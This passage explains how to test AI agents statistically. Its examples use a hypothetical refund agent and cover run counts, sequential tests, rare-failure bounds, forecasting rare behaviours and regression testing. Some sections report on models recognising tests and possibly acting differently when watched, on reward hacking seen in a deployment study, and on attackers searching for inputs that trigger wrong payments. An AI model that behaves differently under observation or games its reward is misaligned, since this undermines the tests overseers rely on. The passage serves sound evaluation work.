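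Tasks can also be related to one another. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, tripled once he allowed for this grouping. If the shop writes ten tasks about the same policy clause, it should treat them as a group too. The usual correction for grouping is unreliable when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 groups, and by that standard 20 tasks are too few for a trustworthy error bar.

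How much repeats help depends on the question. If the shop wants to know how the agent will handle new requests, the variance between tasks, *B*, counts in full. If it only wants to know whether the agent has changed on these 20 tasks, *B* doesn't count, and the variance is *W*/(*NR*), which every repeat reduces. Zhou and colleagues found that, on their programming problems, an interval from pooled runs was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

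*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* ran three models under two control programs and two temperature settings, ten times each, on the same 500 programming tasks. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs, and the spread was no smaller at temperature zero. With the median amount of variation, detecting a two-point improvement between agents with 80% power would require nine runs of the whole set per agent. Detecting a one-point improvement would require 36 runs, or 18,000 task attempts per agent.

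When a test has few tasks, a single task can determine the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300.

**Dividing a budget.** Suppose that writing a task and checking its answer costs *c*ₜ, and each run costs *c*ᵣ. A budget *M* then pays for *N* = *M*/(*c*ₜ + *Rc*ᵣ) tasks. Putting this into the variance formula gives

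Variance = (*Bc*ₜ + *Wc*ᵣ + *RBc*ᵣ + *Wc*ₜ/*R*) / *M*

Only the last two terms in the bracket depend on *R*. One rises with *R* and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the best number of repeats:

*R** = √(*Wc*ₜ / *Bc*ᵣ)

Suppose a task costs the shop £6 and a run costs 10p. Zhou and colleagues found that *W* was about 0.28 times *B*. With that ratio, *R** is √(0.28 × 60), or about four. A budget of £640 could then buy any of these tests:

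| Runs of each task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 100 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 58 | 3.0 points |

Running each task four times instead of once hardly changes precision, but a tester who runs each task only once cannot tell a split agent from an even one. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend running each task two or three times in a pilot to estimate *B* and *W*, then spending the rest of the budget on new tasks. If the shop already has thousands of real requests with checked answers, new tasks cost it almost nothing, so it should run each one once.

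On their problems, even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, because a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. The problems were short programming tasks, run at a temperature of 0.3. Repeats would help more with an agent like Kimi-K3, whose results on most tasks varied from run to run.

Setting the temperature to zero is no substitute for repeats. It changes the agent under test, and Miller shows that it can also make the score less precise. In his example, a model's success rates on true/false questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each rate becomes 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

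### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A fixed test requires the shop to complete all 82 runs even if the first ten fail. But Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) warn in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* that repeating a fixed-size test as results arrive, and stopping at the first alarm, inflates the false-alarm rate. For example, a standard two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time if the tester checks it at ten evenly spaced points.

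The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem for factory inspection in the 1940s. His method, from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), is the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit a worsened agent than an unchanged one. For the refund agent, it works like this:

1. The shop chooses the two success rates, 93% and 83%, and the two error rates, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall.
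2. The score starts at zero. Each pass adds ln(0.83/0.93), which is −0.114. Each failure adds ln(0.17/0.07), which is +0.887.
3. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25, testing stops and the agent passes.
4. If the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05), or +2.89, testing stops and the agent fails.
5. Between these limits, the shop runs another session.

One failure outweighs almost eight passes, because failures are much rarer in an unchanged agent. A tester can work out the stopping points beforehand:

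| Failures so far | Agent passes at run | Agent fails if the latest failure came by run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 29 | – |
| 2 | 38 | – |
| 3 | 47 | – |
| 4 | 55 | 9 |
| 5 | 64 | 18 |
| 6 | 73 | 27 |

The average number of runs is the average final score divided by the average change in score per run. If the agent has worsened, each run adds an average of 0.83 × (−0.114) + 0.17 × 0.887 = 0.056 to the score. The test ends at the upper limit 90% of the time and at the lower limit 10% of the time, so the average final score is 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.056 gives about 42 runs. The same calculation for an unchanged agent gives 46. Both estimates are slightly too low because the last run usually moves the score a little past the limit.

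Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average at these two success rates. The saving is smaller if the true rate lies between them. At about 89%, the effects of passes and failures on the score nearly cancel out, and the test takes about 64 runs on average. Some tests will exceed 82 runs, so the shop should set a maximum, say 150, and call the result inconclusive if the score is still between the limits then.

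The SPRT also assumes independent runs, so each session should use a newly drawn task unless the shop wants a verdict on only one task. Bhardwaj adds that a provider may return a stored answer to a repeated request or update the model during the test. He recommends varying the seed, shuffling the order of runs and finishing quickly.

**Tests that allow stopping at any time.** The shop may want to stop a test for an unplanned reason, such as running out of money. Statisticians call a test anytime-valid if its false-alarm rate stays within the stated limit no matter when the tester stops. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets against the claim that the agent is unchanged. If the claim is true and the odds are fair, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at £20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

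For the refund agent, a pass would multiply the gambler's money by 0.89 and a failure would multiply it by 2.43. These multipliers are the SPRT's steps before taking logarithms. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that such a test is equivalent to an SPRT without the lower limit. The betting approach also works in harder cases, where the tester has no single worsened rate in mind. For example, *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses it to rank several models.

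Zhou, Xie and Liu use the approach to reduce human grading. Their method decides whether an update has improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by less than a set tolerance. A model grades every answer, and people check selected answers until the evidence is conclusive. A common way of selecting answers rarely picks those on which the grader is confident. In the researchers' simulations, this selection method needed more human checks as the grader's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Because it rarely checks confident verdicts, each one it does check has to stand for many others. A single wrong verdict among them could wipe out the gambler's money, so every bet has to be small. The new method checks confident verdicts more often when an error in them would matter more, and it needed fewer human checks than the alternatives. The researchers tested it on question-answering systems, not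 on agents.

### AgentAssay's trials

Bhardwaj built the SPRT into AgentAssay because repeated runs can be expensive. He estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000–75,000 if a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5–15. His own 7,605 trials were much simpler and cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. They used five models in online shopping, customer support and programming settings.

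In the main comparison, the fixed test used 100 runs and the SPRT used 22, a saving of 78%. Every model passed every run, so this figure is little guide to how the SPRT would perform on an unreliable agent. Without failures, the score moves down by the same amount each time and the SPRT always stops at the same point, just as the refund agent's test would always stop after 20 straight passes. Anyone could therefore have calculated the saving without running a model. Bhardwaj reports a mean of 22 runs with a standard deviation of zero.

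AgentAssay can also summarise each trace as a "fingerprint", a list of numbers such as how many steps the agent took and how often it used each tool. Bhardwaj reports that comparing fingerprints detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time, while comparing pass rates detected none. But he did not deliberately make any agent worse, so the trials cannot show whether the fingerprints would detect a real regression, or how many of the reported detections were false alarms. He says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

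The largest claimed saving, 100%, comes from analysing old traces instead of running the agent. This works for some checks, such as whether an agent ever broke a rule. But as the paper acknowledges, it cannot show whether a new version is worse, because the new version has no traces yet.

AgentAssay's rule for comparing two versions also has a flaw. It reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the measured fall is at least as large as the smallest fall the shop wants to detect. If the shop sets this minimum at ten points and the true fall is also ten, the measured fall will be below ten about half the time, so the test will miss about half of such regressions however many runs it uses. The paper gives the power in this case as 90%. A shop should set the minimum well below the fall it wants to catch. One worked example is also wrong. It gives an average of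 34 runs to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, but the paper's formula gives about 54.

Bhardwaj, the paper's only author, tested his own tool, but its code is public, so others can check it. The sample-size formulas and the SPRT are standard statistical methods and do not depend on his trials.

### Testing many scenarios at once

The refund shop might want separate verdicts on 50 kinds of request, such as late returns and damaged goods. If the agent is unchanged and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the shop will get two or three false alarms on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. AgentAssay fails the whole suite if any scenario fails, so about nine in ten harmless updates would fail.

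The simplest remedy is to divide the false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each scenario then has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm in the suite is at most 5%. For a fixed test, this raises the number of runs per scenario from 82 to 162. The SPRT adds fewer runs when most scenarios are unchanged. Its average rises only from 46 runs to 52 for an unchanged scenario, but from 42 to 104 for a worsened one.

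AgentAssay uses a less strict procedure, Holm's method, which also keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Each test's *p*-value is the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if the agent has not changed. The tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49 and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Every scenario before that one triggers an alarm.

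*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Holm's method controls the chance of any false alarm, while Benjamini–Hochberg controls the expected share of alarms that are false. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the *j*th smallest *p*-value with 0.05 × *j*/50, finds the largest *j* for which the *p*-value is within this limit, and raises an alarm for that scenario and all those with smaller *p*-values. Suppose the five smallest *p*-values are 0.0004, 0.0009, 0.0025, 0.0038 and 0.02, and the rest are above 0.05. Holm's method gives two alarms and Benjamini–Hochberg gives four. Holm's method suits decisions about whether to block a release, where one false alarm could block it needlessly. If staff are only choosing which scenarios to investigate, they can accept a few false alarms in order to miss fewer real problems.

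The shop could also retest each flagged scenario with new runs and raise an alarm only if it fails again. An unchanged scenario would fail both tests 0.25% of the time, so the chance of any false alarm among the 50 falls from 92% to about 12%. Few scenarios need the second test, so it adds few runs, but the power falls from 90% to 81% because a worsened scenario has to fail twice.

Choosing the best of several results causes a similar error. If the shop tries ten prompts on 100 sessions each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 93%, the best will score nearly 97% on average. The shop should test the winning prompt again on new sessions before reporting its success rate or using that rate as the baseline for later tests.

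## What a test suite cannot cover

The tests in the previous section can detect a fall of a few percentage points in the success rate. Critical failures, such as paying the wrong person, need a different calculation, because the shop tolerates them in only one in 100,000 sessions. A test of ordinary size will almost never contain a failure that rare.

### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose the agent completes *n* independent test sessions without a critical failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still fits the result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

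(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

After 1,000 sessions without a critical failure, the upper bound on the critical failure rate is 0.3%. The shop handles 20,000 sessions a day, so it still can't rule out 60 critical failures a day. An agent with a true rate of one in 100,000 would pass the same test 99% of the time, and in deployment it would fail critically about once every five days.

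To rule out failure rates above one in 100,000, the shop needs about 300,000 test sessions without a failure, as many sessions as its customers have in 15 days. At 10p a run, that costs £30,000. If one session fails, the shop needs about 474,000 in total. An agent that only just met the limit would have a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 sessions without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true failure rate of about one in 2.8 million.

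The sessions must also be independent, so running 1,000 tasks 300 times each would not count as 300,000 sessions. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the shop needs 333,000 clean sessions instead of 300,000. If it also wrongly flags 3% of good sessions, as the model grader in an earlier example did, staff would have to check about 10,000 false alarms. Fixed rules, such as a check that the payment went to the account that placed the order, avoid most of this work.

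Small tests also hide differences between models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimated very low error rates on school mathematics problems generated from templates. On one template, the rate was 0.025% for a version of gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Either model would probably answer 1,000 such problems without a mistake, although the Qwen model fails more than twice as often.

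### Why testing alone cannot prove extreme reliability

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the software fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

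The two NASA researchers also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six real programs, they calculated that finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions outvote a faulty one. This works only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could show that they do at such low failure rates.

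They allowed an exception for a system that receives one input a day but that engineers can test on ten inputs a second, which could meet the same standard after about 1.3 years of testing. Feasibility depends on how many tests a team can run compared with how many demands the claim covers. Testing the refund agent's limit of one in 100,000 is feasible, but a limit of one in a billion would take 3 billion clean sessions, which would cost £300 million at 10p each.

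Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a stated belief, called a prior, and updates it with evidence. They showed that, for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system with *t*₀ failure-free hours will run for another *t* hours without failing is

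*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, an agent that has passed 1,000 test sessions has an even chance of a critical failure in its first 1,000 live sessions.

The result assumes that engineers know nothing about a system before they test it, when in fact they know something. Littlewood and Strigini accepted this but doubted that the knowledge is usually strong enough. For example, if all ten systems built with a development method have been highly reliable, and nobody had a prior opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next system is as good is 11/12, or 92%. That leaves far too much doubt to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings,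 which may not match reality.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the same two researchers looked back at the debate and stood by their main argument, but rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what tests can prove. They also noted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which shifts the doubt to the test software and the grader. For the refund shop, 300,000 sessions with simulated customers are only as informative as the simulation is realistic.

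### Adding evidence from before the test

Later researchers looked for a careful way to use prior knowledge. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors have evidence for all of these. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target *ε*. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. After *n* runs without failure, the confidence that the true rate is at most *p*, a looser limit than *ε*, is then at least

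*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The worst case is a system that either just meets the target or just misses the limit, because runs without failures are weak evidence for one over the other.

The researchers applied the method to self-driving cars. By the rule of three, an assessor who uses no prior knowledge needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million miles. One who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million, more than the assessor who uses no prior knowledge.

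The same formula gives these figures for the refund agent:

| Confidence before testing that the critical failure rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean sessions needed to show at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| No prior used | 300,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 10% | 571,000 |

The shop would need a good reason for starting at 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come from a simple safety system, built without machine learning, that engineers can verify by ordinary means. The shop's equivalent would be a payment tool that can pay only the account that placed the order (see "Monitoring live use and limiting the cost of failures"). Confidence in the language model itself is harder to justify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) notes that assessors can sometimes treat a simple protection system as possibly free of faults,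 but cannot do the same for driving software that relies on machine learning.

The method also requires far more testing after a failure. For a somewhat stricter claim about self-driving cars, a single death raises the requirement from about 190 million miles to 3.9 billion, even for the assessor who started at 90%. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) compared the cautious approach with a standard prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. One claim required 4,602 failure-free runs under the standard prior and about 47,000 under a cautious one. They warn that even small departures from independence between runs can matter a great deal, and that claims of extreme reliability still depend heavily on the prior. Prior evidence can shorten a test, but the assessor then has to defend that evidence.

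Another reply is to gather the missing runs gradually from real use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work by Bishop and colleagues on staged deployment, in which a system starts with little exposure and gets more as its record of safe operation grows. The shop could begin with small refunds for a few customers.

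### What coverage measures count

Statistical tests treat sessions as random draws. Programmers also ask how much of a program their tests have exercised, which they call coverage, and usually count lines or branches of code. Since much of an agent's behaviour comes from its prompt and model, Bhardwaj proposes other counts for AgentAssay:

| Coverage | What the tester counts | What the count ignores |
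|---|---|---|
| Tools | The share of available tools that the agent called at least once | How it used them; one trivial call is enough |
| Paths | Distinct sequences of actions and tool calls, as a share of an estimated total | The values passed to the tools |
| States | Distinct situations, defined by the position in the control logic, stored values and recent conversation | Differences between situations that the tester has grouped together |
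| Boundaries | The share of tool inputs tested at or near their extremes, such as a £0 refund | Unusual combinations of ordinary values |
| Models | The share of supported language models tested | How thoroughly each was tested |

Nobody can list every path an agent might take, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If testing finds *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appeared once and *f*₂ appeared twice, the estimate is *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). Suppose the refund agent took 40 distinct paths during testing, 12 of them once and four twice. The estimated total is 58, and coverage, the share of that total already observed, is 69%. If the next session follows a new path, the estimate rises to about 62 and coverage falls to 66%, even though the testing has become more thorough.

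Full coverage would not show that the agent is correct. A single session that looks up an order, searches the policy and makes a payment can use all three tools, and it follows the same path whether the agent pays £36 or £40. Coverage could also miss the double credit in an earlier example. If the first request had really failed, the agent would have made the same calls in the same order, and the customer would have received the right amount. Coverage is more useful for finding gaps, such as a store-credit tool that no test has ever called.

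For a mixture-of-experts model, a tester could also count which experts the tests have used. The tests can probably reach every expert easily, but not every combination of experts. If a layer has 128 experts and sends each token to eight of them, that layer alone has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations. 300,000 sessions of 2,000 tokens each would supply 600 million tokens, enough to reach at most 0.04% of those combinations.

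Many of these combinations may never occur in practice, so nobody knows how many a test suite should cover. An unusual message could still activate experts that were rarely used together in training, and the model is plausibly less reliable in those cases, though this has not been shown. Bhardwaj's measures do not cover the model's internals, and a customer of a hosted model usually can't see which experts it used. Even a tester with full access would learn little from triggering a combination once, because the same experts produce different outputs for different inputs.

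### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test with no failures may still contain warning signs. Some requests may have come close to causing a failure, and a tester who can measure how close may be able to estimate what will happen with many more requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a method. It works as follows:

1. The tester collects 100 to 1,000 requests of the kind that the model will receive in use.
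2. For each request, the tester measures the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. The researchers call this the elicitation probability, *p*.
3. The tester converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and takes the ten highest scores.
4. The tester plots these scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fits a straight line.
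5. Extending the line gives the elicitation probability to expect from the worst request among 10,000 or 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The line means that −ln *p* for the worst request shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 refund requests has a 10⁻⁴ probability of causing a payment to the wrong person, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻³ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. It should shrink by another quarter to 2.25 for 10,000 requests, and then to about 1.69 for 100,000, where the worst request would cause a wrong payment about 2% of the time.

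Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

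The forecasts assume that test requests come from the same source as later requests and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. With only ten points, one odd request can shift the forecast. The researchers never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand, and they did not test users who change their requests in response to the model's answers.

Cost is another obstacle for the refund shop. The researchers obtained most of their elicitation probabilities with little compute, by calculating how likely the model was to write one particular harmful sentence. An agent's failure can take many forms and depends on several steps, so the shop would have to run each request repeatedly. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁴ takes tens of thousands of runs of a single request, so testing 1,000 requests would take tens of millions of runs and cost far more than 300,000 ordinary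 sessions.

Newer methods try to concentrate runs where failures are more likely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose one refund session in 100 involves two customers with the same name, and the agent pays the wrong one in one such session in 1,000. The agent then pays the wrong customer in one refund session in 100,000. A tester who starts 10,000 runs from saved states of sessions with matching names should see about ten of these failures. The same number of ordinary runs would probably show none.

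The tester in this example had to know that matching names were risky. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using signals from inside the model to judge which half-written answers are heading towards a failure, then giving those answers more of the sampling budget. The method gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety tasks, but it needs access to the model's internals, so a provider could use it more easily than the shop could.

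### Inputs that differ from the test

Every calculation so far assumes that live requests resemble the test requests. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability can vary greatly from one user to another, and that nobody could calculate its reliability in one setting from tests in another. Research on agents has not filled this gap. In the survey by Mirto and colleagues, 105 of the 262 papers dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether results stay valid over time.

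Zhao and colleagues calculated how much extra testing a small doubt about a new setting can require. Suppose a self-driving car has covered 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough to support the claim in the earlier example. If the assessor is 99% confident that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs to drive another 19 million miles there without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million. The shop would face the same difficulty if it extended its agent from British customers to German ones.

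Hostile users are a harder problem because they search for the requests most likely to make the system fail, and a low average failure rate gives no protection against that. Suppose a certain phrase makes the agent pay the wrong account 1% of the time, and an ordinary customer would write it once in ten million sessions. The phrase adds almost nothing to the average failure rate, and 300,000 sessions without a failure would not rule it out. But a fraudster who found the phrase and sent it 300 times would have a 95% chance of at least one success, and could then share it with others.

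Testers can also search for such phrases, by hand or with software. Jones and colleagues point out that this search can find failures too rare to ever come up in practice, or miss real ones because it tried the wrong phrases. The shop should report the results of its attack tests separately from its failure rate for ordinary customers, since attack tests show what a determined person can achieve but don't measure how often anyone will try.

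### Models that recognise a test

A test can also differ from real use because the model notices that it is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. They gave 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. They scored each model by how often it rated a randomly chosen test session as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

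The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer still, so a tester should assume that they can often tell when they are being tested. The study measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

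Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested, and Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. The effect probably depends on the model and on what the test measures, so a tester can't apply a standard correction.

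If the refund agent recognises a test, it might check identities more carefully than it would with real customers because it suspects that somebody is watching, or less carefully because it assumes that no real money will move. Finding no remarks about tests in the traces does not prove that the agent was unaware, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The shop can at least remove obvious clues, such as customers who are all called Jane Smith or orders that all cost £100.

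### Tests rebuilt from real conversations

The most direct way to make tests realistic is to build them from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the rates.

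The study compared the rebuilt conversations with a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the rebuilt conversations gave the correct direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. Predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. In the rebuilt conversations, the new model suspected a test about as rarely as models do in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

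The method did less well against the simpler assumption that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The researchers had predicted in advance that the method would be more accurate than this assumption for GPT-5.4. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. Where rates changed a lot, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases, but nobody knows before release which rates those will be. The worst forecast was for a form of reward hacking that occurred 35 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7.

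The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system, especially in their tools. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for a chatbot but less so for the refund agent, whose tools read and change records. To replay last week's conversations, the shop would have to restore each order to its state at the time and replace the payment tool with a harmless copy. The method also tests one reply at a time, while many of the agent's failures develop over several steps.

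Rebuilt conversations may still contain clues. In the *EvalDetectBench* study, models' judgements depended partly on which company's model had written the conversation, even after the researchers regenerated up to nine of the last messages. The researchers recommend using conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did. A shop switching to another company's model can't do this, because all of its old conversations contain the previous model's replies.

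Outside assessors rarely have access to private conversations. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still useful forecasts. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) presents such data as a complement to hand-written tests, which can be narrow, unrepresentative or easy to recognise as tests.

Tests that use real traffic can still miss rare failures. OpenAI's researchers expected to detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 3 in 100,000, which is three times the refund shop's limit for critical failures. Old conversations also contain only the attacks people have already tried. The shop could use old conversations to estimate how often ordinary customers will get the wrong refund, and write its own tests for fraud and for cases such as matching names.

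## Retesting after changes and detecting unannounced ones

The shop can test its own changes to the refund agent before they reach customers, but the provider can make changes on its servers without warning, so the shop has to look for those changes.

Suppose the agent often charges the 10% restocking fee to customers who received the wrong item. To fix this, the shop adds a sentence to the prompt telling the agent to search the policy for exceptions before it works out a refund. The shop can check the new version in five stages, which become more realistic and more risky as they go on:

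| Stage | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Record the configuration | Changes nobody meant to release, such as an outdated policy index | Whether a change is good or bad |
| Replay stored traces | Faults in the shop's own code | What the model does with the new prompt |
| Rerun the regression set | Lower success on known kinds of request | Kinds of request that nobody put in the set |
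| Run the new version beside the old one | Problems with live requests, data and timing | How customers respond to the new version, and what its payments do |
| Give it a small share of customers | Failures in complete, real sessions | Rare failures, and harm that appears later |

### Recording the configuration

The record should cover everything on the agent's dependency map that the shop can identify, including the prompt, tools, permissions, policy text and named model version. For files, the shop can store a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If every trace includes these codes, engineers can tell which version of the agent handled a session. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists versioned traces among an agent's core components and recommends removing personal data from them where necessary.

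The shop can also use the record to see what to restore if the new version fails. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration, not just the model. If the shop rebuilt its policy index for the new prompt and then restored only the old prompt, it would be running a combination that nobody had tested.

### Replaying stored traces

A stored trace can turn a past failure into a repeatable test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that records the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or decides what to do next. A developer can replay the whole session from the recording, or use what the paper calls cut-point replay, which runs chosen steps live with new code and takes the rest from the recording.

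In one of the six test incidents, an agent used an order number as the refund amount. The fix was a payment tool that refuses refunds above a fixed cap. Cut-point replay sends the model's recorded request to the new tool, which should refuse it. If the tool's reply also came from the recording, the test would show the bad payment again whether or not the fix worked. The tests took the model's first answer from the recording and ran the tool and the model's next step live. In all six incidents, cut-point replay failed the faulty code and passed both the fixed code and harmless edits. The tests used a simulated model, so they made no paid calls. With a real model, a team would pay for every model step it ran live.

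Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the fixed tools, and the cut-point tests detected 51. None of the other 141 let the recorded unsafe action through, but these recordings could not have detected 110 of them, because each recording tests only one input. For example, a replay of the agent's attempt to refund £48,213 would pass even if someone had mistyped a £200 cap as £2,000. The researchers wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and used a simulated model, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would find.

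Replay is a weak test of the shop's new prompt. If the model's answers come from the recording, the new prompt has no effect on them. If the model runs live, its first decision is informative, but the session may soon depart from the recording. Suppose the old agent searched the policy for "restocking fee" and the new one searches for "wrong colour". The recording has no result for the new search. Chronicle matches replies to calls by tool name and call order, so as described it would return the old search's result. If the new agent makes an extra search, the replay stops with an error. A deterministic server would not help, because the missing information comes from the tools and the customer.

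### Rerunning the regression set

A regression set is a collection of tasks the shop reruns after every change. It should include common requests and every past failure the shop has understood. These runs use the live model and a test copy of the order database, so the new agent can run any search.

An overall score can hide a regression. Suppose one request in ten concerns a wrong item. If success on these requests falls from 93% to 75% while success on all others rises to 95%, the average stays at 93%, but 360 more customers with wrong items get a bad result each day. Results on single tasks are also unreliable, because a non-deterministic agent sometimes fails a task by chance. *CASPER* (2026) supports looking for regressions in groups of related cases on which the model performs uniformly well or badly.

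*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes grouping tests by the risk they cover and setting a separate limit for each group. A new version that misses any limit goes to a person for review. The paper's example for a programming assistant requires a pass rate above 95% on complex database code, correct formatting every time, and no security violations. The refund shop could set separate limits for wrong items, late returns and store credit. Each group then needs enough runs for its own verdict (see "Deciding how many runs a test needs").

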